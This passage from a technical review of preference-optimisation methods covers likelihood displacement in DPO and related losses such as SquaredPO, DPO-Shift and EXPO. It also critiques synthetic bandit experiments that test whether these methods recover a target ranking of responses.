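The responses that gain probability also change during a run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front. This variant is harmless, but it was far more probable than either "No" or "Never". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

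IPO has this problem too. In the same OLMo test, "Yes" gained 0.50 after 25 steps, while "No" gained only 0.15. The falls were smaller than DPO's in most rows, but the IPO runs used a tenth of DPO's learning rate and a different penalty strength, so this comparison does not show that IPO's loss is safer.

### What decides whether the winner falls

For longer responses, the gradient step above gives a simple condition. The winner's log-probability changes in proportion to

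$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l,$$

so it falls when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be larger. For example, let $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 5$. The winner then changes by −1 and the loser by −4, in arbitrary units, so the gap widens by 3 while both fall.

Razin and colleagues derive a similar measure from the hidden embeddings, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared norm of the winner's sum. They trained models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. The winners' log-probabilities fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest. The number of edits separating the responses did not predict displacement.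 In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often the longer response, which fits the condition that its gradient must be larger.

Interactions between pairs also matter. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient step raises a response's probability if its actual win rate in the data exceeds the win rate predicted by the current policy's implicit rewards. By this rule, the probability of a response that appears only once, as a winner, should always rise, because its actual win rate is 100% and the predicted rate is lower.

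A single training step on one pair behaved as predicted, although it also raised a response similar in meaning to the winner. When the step used a whole dataset, many of the winners fell. The theorem's formula for the change includes only a response's own gradient, so it leaves out the effect of updates to other responses. Kim and colleagues attribute these drops partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect another.

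Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the models had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the loss lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. As in the example with "No" and "Never", probability moved from both responses in a pair to answers with the opposite meaning.

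Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred responses did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the method requires discarding most of the data. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

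### Persistence across epochs and SquaredPO

Displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses, can continue throughout training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in every later epoch. The share was much lower for Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 93.72% fell again in the second, but only 35.57% fell in all four.

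Pipano and colleagues base their explanation on the penalty for leaving the reference model. DPO's loss is equally consistent with the usual RLHF objective and with a second one that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset, so that moving probability to other responses carries no penalty. They prove that, under the second objective, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the optimum leaves every response in the dataset, including the winners, with at most $1/e$ (37%) of its reference probability. The loss allows these optima, as it does those that favour unseen responses, but the proof doesn't establish that training will reach them.

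The limit comes from the KL divergence, which is the average over the reference model of $f(t) = t\log t$, where $t$ is a response's trained probability divided by its reference probability. This function has its minimum at $t = 1/e$. Pipano and colleagues show that a replacement must have its minimum at $t \ge 1$ to avoid a forced fall. Their choice, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$, and gives each response the score

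$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

in place of DPO's $\beta\log t$. When a winner's probability falls, $t$ shrinks and the score drops much faster than under DPO, so the loss resists the fall. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. With the minimum at exactly 1, the theorem still allows winners to fall and rules out any rise under the second objective.

In the Reddit experiment, only 4.21% of the winners that fell in the first epoch kept falling under SquaredPO. The next table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

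| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's later decline but never clearly improved on the starting model. It used the standard DPO settings, so tuning them might help.

The same property that prevents displacement makes large reference errors hard to correct. At the $\beta = 0.01$ used in these experiments, lowering the loser's log-probability by 6 brings the SquaredPO loss below $10^{-10}$ if the winner stays at its reference probability. Raising the winner's probability reduces the loss only until it reaches $e$ times its reference value, where the winner's score peaks. Widening the gap by more than about 7 therefore barely reduces the loss, and a pair with a reference log-ratio of 20 would stay in the wrong order. Pipano and colleagues measured displacement and win rates, but not ranking accuracy.

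### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the loser's influence directly. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_\theta(x,y_w) - \omega\,u_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The winner's log-probability then changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \omega\,g_w\cdot g_l$. In the numerical example above, $\omega = 0.75$ turns the winner's change from −1 into +0.25. The loser's fall shrinks from 4 to 1.75, so the gap widens by 2 instead of 3.

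The paper derives the conditions for this trade-off in a single training step. A smaller $\omega$ leaves the preferred response more probable if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive, and it slows the growth of the gap if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is less than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. For a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback's test set, the first condition held for 71.4% of pairs and the second for 81.7%. In full training runs, lowering $\omega$ made the preferred responses more probable and reduced reward accuracy, though only slightly at $\omega = 0.95$. Training with $\omega = 1.05$, which pushes the rejected response's probability down harder than DPO does, soon made the model produce unreadable text.

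With $\omega = 0.95$, the preferred responses in the test set had a perplexity of 4.5 under DPO-Shift, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about 0.22 under DPO-Shift and 0.05 under DPO.

The benefit for generated responses is less certain. On MT-Bench, 7 of 16 DPO-Shift settings beat DPO for Llama 3 8B, and 3 of 16 for Qwen 2 7B. The best DPO-Shift scores were 6.74 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 for Qwen, but choosing the best of 16 settings favours DPO-Shift. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates over DPO when $\omega$ is close to 1, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer. This favours DPO-Shift because it is designed to keep such answers probable.

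## Synthetic experiments with a known target ranking

When a model trained on human data disagrees with a preference label, it is hard to tell which is wrong. In a synthetic experiment, the experimenter chooses the rewards or preference probabilities, generates labels from them, trains a policy, and checks whether it ranks the responses in the prescribed order. Most of these experiments use one prompt and a short list of responses, a setting known as a bandit problem.

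### Designing a test of recovery

DPO and IPO both recover the full ranking if the reference model is uniform, the policy is tabular, preferences fit Bradley–Terry, labels occur in their true proportions, raters compare all pairs equally often, and training reaches the optimum. These conditions are a natural baseline because, if an experiment changes one of them and the ranking comes out wrong, that change is the likely cause.

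*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses 100 responses with a linear reward and draws 500,000 training instances from a distribution with two peaks. It fits a reward to Bradley–Terry labels, then gets the policy by multiplying the data distribution, which acts as the reference model, by the exponential of that reward. Even with a perfectly learned reward, responses between the peaks could be less probable than worse ones at the low-reward peak. The paper looks at where most of the probability ends up, which does not show whether the policy ranks all the responses correctly.

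An experiment with a restricted policy class tests misspecification only if the target lies outside that class. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares a tabular policy over 10 responses with a log-linear policy that has 10 weights and 50 responses per prompt. In the log-linear problem, the true reward is a weighted sum of the policy's own features, so the policy can express the optimum exactly. In the three-response example for AuxDPO, the one-parameter policy cannot express the target.

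Label noise, pair counts and the stopping rule can interact. *ShiQ* (2025) trains DPO on 10,000 pairs drawn from three responses with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The response with the higher reward is always labelled as preferred, and the two sampling distributions mostly produce the worst response. If each pair takes one response from each distribution, only about 4% of the pairs with two different responses compare the best two. In that case, DPO's first gradient step from the uniform reference model raises the probability of the middle response more than that of the best one. Further training corrects this, but an experimenter who stopped early would record the middle response as ranked above the best.

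*ShiQ* measures success by regret, the shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective, and reports that DPO converges to a biased solution because the labels do not follow Bradley–Terry. A policy can rank responses correctly and still have higher regret than one that does not rank them. For example, at $\beta = 1$, a policy that nearly always gives the best response has a regret of 0.60, while the untrained uniform policy has a regret of 0.17.

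### DPO and IPO on three labels

Azar and colleagues used bandit problems to support their argument that DPO ignores the reference model when labels are one-sided. When the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$, while DPO's gives it 100%.

The first training experiment has three responses and the labels a over b, b over c, and a over c. It trained a tabular policy, starting from a uniform reference model, for 18,000 steps on batches of nine labels, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Each run was repeated ten times with almost identical results. DPO put nearly all the probability on response a at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed closer to uniform when the penalty was strong.

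IPO's final probabilities follow from its loss, which sets a log-ratio gap of $1/(3\tau)$ between neighbouring responses. The table also shows what would happen if the reference model ranked the responses in reverse order, which the experiment does not test.

| Reference probabilities of a, b, c | Method | Final probabilities of a, b, c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | IPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | a, b, c |
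| Uniform | IPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.56, 0.29, 0.15 | a, b, c |
| Uniform | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.96, 0.03, 0.001 | a, b, c |
| Uniform | DPO, any $\beta$ | approaches 1, 0, 0 | a, b, c |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | IPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.16, 0.35, 0.49 | c, b, a |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | IPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.24, 0.37, 0.38 | c, b, a |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.90, 0.10, 0.01 | a, b, c |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | DPO, any $\beta$ | approaches 1, 0, 0 | a, b, c |

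With the uniform reference model, both methods recover the full order, as Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) notes. DPO's curves for b and c merge near zero on a plot, but b is still about 150 times as probable as c when the probability of a reaches 0.993. The experiment isolates the effect of one-sided labels on the size of the gaps between responses, and it supports IPO on that point.

IPO limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the drawback of this limit does not appear when the reference model is uniform. With the reversed reference model, IPO recovers the full order only if $\tau$ is below about 0.30, whereas DPO recovers it at any $\beta$ if training continues long enough. A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions about order recovery from the two halves of the table.

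### An unseen response and a puzzling winner

The second training experiment is meant to show what happens to a response, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO again ignores the reference model, while IPO lowers the probability of c gradually as $\tau$ falls. But the dataset as printed contains only the labels a over b and b over a, so neither loss depends on c, and a tabular policy would keep all three probabilities near one third.

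A third label, b over c, would explain the reported behaviour. DPO would then drive the probability of c toward zero and split the rest between a and b, and IPO would give c a probability of 0.23 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.003 at $\tau = 0.1$. With or without that label, the experiment tests how a method treats sparse data, and the labels define at most a partial order to recover.

The last experiment uses exact preference probabilities for four responses:

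| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 |

Majority preferences among responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so there is no full majority order, but response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO picks response 4 at $\tau = 0.1$, while DPO picks response 1 because response 1 beats response 2 by such a wide margin.

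The DPO result conflicts with the theory. If raters compare all pairs equally often, DPO's optimum follows the Borda scores, and response 4 has the highest score. Solving the conditions for the optimum gives implicit rewards of about 0, −0.52, −0.26 and 0.85 for responses 1 to 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, response 4 should therefore have a probability above 99.9%. IPO's optimum is less extreme, giving response 4 a probability of 78% and response 1 a probability of 12%.

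Stopping early does not explain the result either. Whenever a tabular policy gives responses 1 and 4 equal probability, the next small gradient step on the exact loss favours response 4. Unequal pair counts, an unlucky sample of labels or an error in the setup could put response 1 first. The experiment is meant to isolate the effect of preferences that fit no single reward scale, but it isn't good evidence that such preferences make DPO pick the wrong winner.

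### EXPO and proportional targets

The EXPO losses aim for the policy whose probabilities match the preferences in proportion. Hu and colleagues give two versions. The compositional version is the TYPO loss, and the regression version averages two probabilities. Let $p_\theta$ be $\pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. The loss is

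$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_\theta - \lambda\,p_{\text{ref}} - (1-\lambda)\big)^2\Big], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If a share $a$ of the labels on an isolated pair favours the better response, the optimum gives that response a share $\lambda p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)a$ of the pair's probability, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is now its share under the reference model. The order is right when this exceeds one half. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a 62.5% majority corrects any reference error. At $\lambda = 0.5$, if the reference model gives the better response almost no probability, even unanimous labels raise its share only to about one half.

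In the main bandit experiment, the target probabilities for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Raters prefer a to b 67% of the time, b to c 75% and a to c 86%, which fits Bradley–Terry exactly. Hu and colleagues compared the compositional EXPO loss with DPO, IPO and f-DPO, which replaces DPO's KL penalty with another divergence. They trained tabular policies with Adam for 1,000 passes through the data, or 3,000 for f-DPO. At a penalty strength of $10^{-5}$, EXPO reached the target, and the other three put essentially all their probability on a.

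This isolates the loss of variety when the penalty is very weak. It does not show a failure to recover the order, since the optimum for DPO or IPO still ranks the responses a, b, c. The result also depends on the penalty strength:

| Method | Optimal probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|
| Target | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.999, 0.001, under 0.001 |
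| IPO, $\tau = 0.25$ | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 |
| EXPO, $\lambda$ near 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

DPO and IPO can come close to the target at a suitable regularization strength, but at $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice for language models, DPO already puts nearly all its probability on response $a$.

The runs with the weakest penalty cannot have reached DPO's optimum. At $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the optimal log-probability gap between a and b is about 69,000, and with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the policy would need roughly 35 million steps to reach it. The curves look flat because a's probability cannot visibly rise further.

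A second experiment adds a prompt on which the reference model is wrong. The target probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the reference model assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. On the other prompt, the reference model already matches the target. Hu and colleagues found that only EXPO improved results on the added prompt while preserving the match on the other.

The first prompt is an unusually hard case for DPO. Raters are indifferent between a and c, so DPO leaves the ratio of their probabilities at its reference value of 3 to 1 for every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ only moves probability from b to the other two. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22, which are further from the target than those of the reference model. IPO also leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. The experiment isolates dependence on the reference model, but a and c are tied in the target, so it cannot show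 whether a method would correct a strict reversal.

The bandit experiments also don't show a likely weakness of the regression version, because their reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are too similar. The regression gradient contains the factor $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$, which is tiny when one response is far more probable than the other. For a pair with a reference log-ratio of 20 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the slope at the start of training is about $3\times10^{-9}$, compared with 0.05 for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and almost 1 for the compositional version. Training with the regression version would barely move the pair, even though its optimum has the right order.

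### A check with two objectives

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) tests MOPO, a method that maximises one kind of preference, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above set thresholds. The test, which also appears in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), uses three responses, two objectives, a uniform reference model and a tabular policy. Each run lasts 20,000 steps.

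- In the first dataset, both objectives rank the responses 1, 2, 3. The policy converges to response 1.
- In the second, the objectives rank them 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2. The policy gives responses 1 and 3 equal probability.
- In the third, the only comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the second objective contradicts itself. The probability of response 3 falls as the penalty weakens.

Agnihotri concludes that MOPO "exactly recovers the optimal policy under some canonical ordering of preferences", but the result reported for the first dataset concerns only the top response. A policy that gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.98, 0.005 and 0.015 would also count as converging to response 1, although it has the other two in the wrong order. MOPO probably recovers the full order here, because its optimum sorts responses by a weighted sum of their Borda scores on the two objectives.

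By the same formula, responses 1 and 3 tie in the second dataset only if both objectives have equal weight. The tie is a reasonable compromise, but it does not follow from the data. The third dataset contains no evidence about response 3, so the fall of response 3 reflects caution toward unseen responses rather than recovery of a ranking.

The second dataset isolates conflict between objectives. The test does not include DPO or IPO, so it cannot show that MOPO orders responses better than they do. MOPO replaces its reference model with a recent policy at regular intervals, which might help it overcome a misordered reference model. This test starts from a uniform reference model, so it cannot show whether that happens.

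A separate synthetic experiment in the dissertation does include DPO, and it shows why the labels need checking against the target ranking. It defines the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ as $r(y)/(r(y)+r(y'))$. This works only for positive rewards, and one of the reward functions is always negative. If two responses have rewards of −0.52 and −1.12, raters would choose the better one only 32% of the time. Another reward function changes sign, so the formula can give values outside the range from 0 to 1. The experiment also compares DPO, which learns only from the labels, with a constrained optimiser that uses the true rewards. DPO's poor results are hard to interpret unless the code used a different formula.

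### The tests side by side

The table adds earlier tests to the ones above, including Fisch and colleagues' test of an implied label, the AuxDPO example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, and Mohri and Zhong's near-synonym test of SA-DPO. The one-word answers come from Razin and colleagues.

| Test | Design | Cause it isolates | Outcome for the order | What it cannot detect |
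|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, three labels | Uniform reference, tabular | One-sided labels | DPO and IPO both right | Reference errors, limited policies |
| Azar and colleagues, unseen response | Uniform reference, tabular | Missing comparisons | No full order to recover | Reference errors |
| Azar and colleagues, four responses | Uniform reference, tabular | Preferences off any single reward scale | IPO right at the top; DPO reportedly wrong, against theory | Order below the top response |
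| Hu and colleagues, one prompt | Reference ties the top two, tabular | Collapse under a weak penalty | DPO, IPO and EXPO all right at the optimum | Reference errors, limited policies |
| Hu and colleagues, two prompts | Reference breaks a tie wrongly, tabular | Dependence on the reference model | DPO and IPO keep the false lead; EXPO nearly removes it | Strict reversals |
| Agnihotri, two objectives | Uniform reference, tabular | Conflicting objectives | Reported only for the top response | Reference errors, limited policies |
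| Fisch and colleagues, implied label | Three responses, tabular | Conflicting target gaps | Right, with smaller gaps under IPO | Unequal pair counts |
| *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* | Uniform reference, one parameter | Limited policy with unequal pair counts | DPO and IPO put the best response last | Reference errors |
| Razin and colleagues, one-word answers | Language models, one labelled pair | Shared hidden embedding | Preferred answer can lose probability during training | Interactions between pairs |
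| Mohri and Zhong, near-synonyms | Llama-3-8B, 100 pairs | Pairs that are hard to separate | SA-DPO separates pairs more than DPO | Whether the labelled order is meaningful |

Tabular policies can express any order, so tests that use them cannot show the effects of misspecification. Neither the AuxDPO example nor any of the tests by Azar, Hu or Agnihotri and their colleagues starts from a reference model that strictly reverses a pair in the target order. This is surprising because the theory is simpler for reference errors than for any other cause. Training a tabular policy on D, E and F would be an easy way to fill the gap.

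### How much a toy test can tell us

A common objection is that we can infer little about a language model from an experiment with three responses, because a language model has shared weights and a far larger set of responses. The training schedules also differ. Azar and colleagues trained their policy on each of its three labels about 54,000 times, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their language models on Anthropic's dialogues for a single pass, which gives DPO's unbounded gaps far less time to develop.

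The advantages seen in bandits also don't transfer reliably to language models. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.3%, below DPO's 16.7%. EXPO's regression version did better, at 20.3%, although its unadjusted win rate was the same as DPO's (14.6%). Argilla describes a Hugging Face comparison in which IPO did well with one model but not with another.

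The collapse onto one response also looks much milder in a real model. On Anthropic's dialogues, the share of distinct word pairs in generated text was 0.29 for DPO and 0.33 to 0.35 for EXPO. DPO's text was less varied, as the bandit experiment would suggest, but its responses were not close to identical. These measurements cover quality and variety, so they don't directly test whether the order transfers.

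If DPO misorders three responses with a tabular policy, exact preferences and perfect optimisation, the failure can be explained without network architecture or noisy data. One such example refutes the claim that DPO always makes better responses more probable. A success in the same setting proves much less, because the setting excludes most of the ways that training can go wrong.

This reply is convincing for reference errors, which need no unusual conditions and are large in measurements on real models. It is weaker when the toy problem is more extreme than real training. For example, a one-parameter policy is far more restricted than a network, and a penalty strength of $10^{-5}$ is far below what developers use. For these failures, one also needs evidence that similar conditions arise in practice. Even for reference errors, a bandit shows only that the failure is possible, not how often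 it occurs.

Some experiments fall between the two extremes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts with tabular problems that have known rewards and a highly non-uniform reference model. It then fine-tunes a language model on IMDb film reviews, with an automatic score as the reward, and finally uses Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The IMDb setting seems the most promising for testing whether training recovers the full order, because the score can rank any set of responses from a real network. The paper instead uses it to measure the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.
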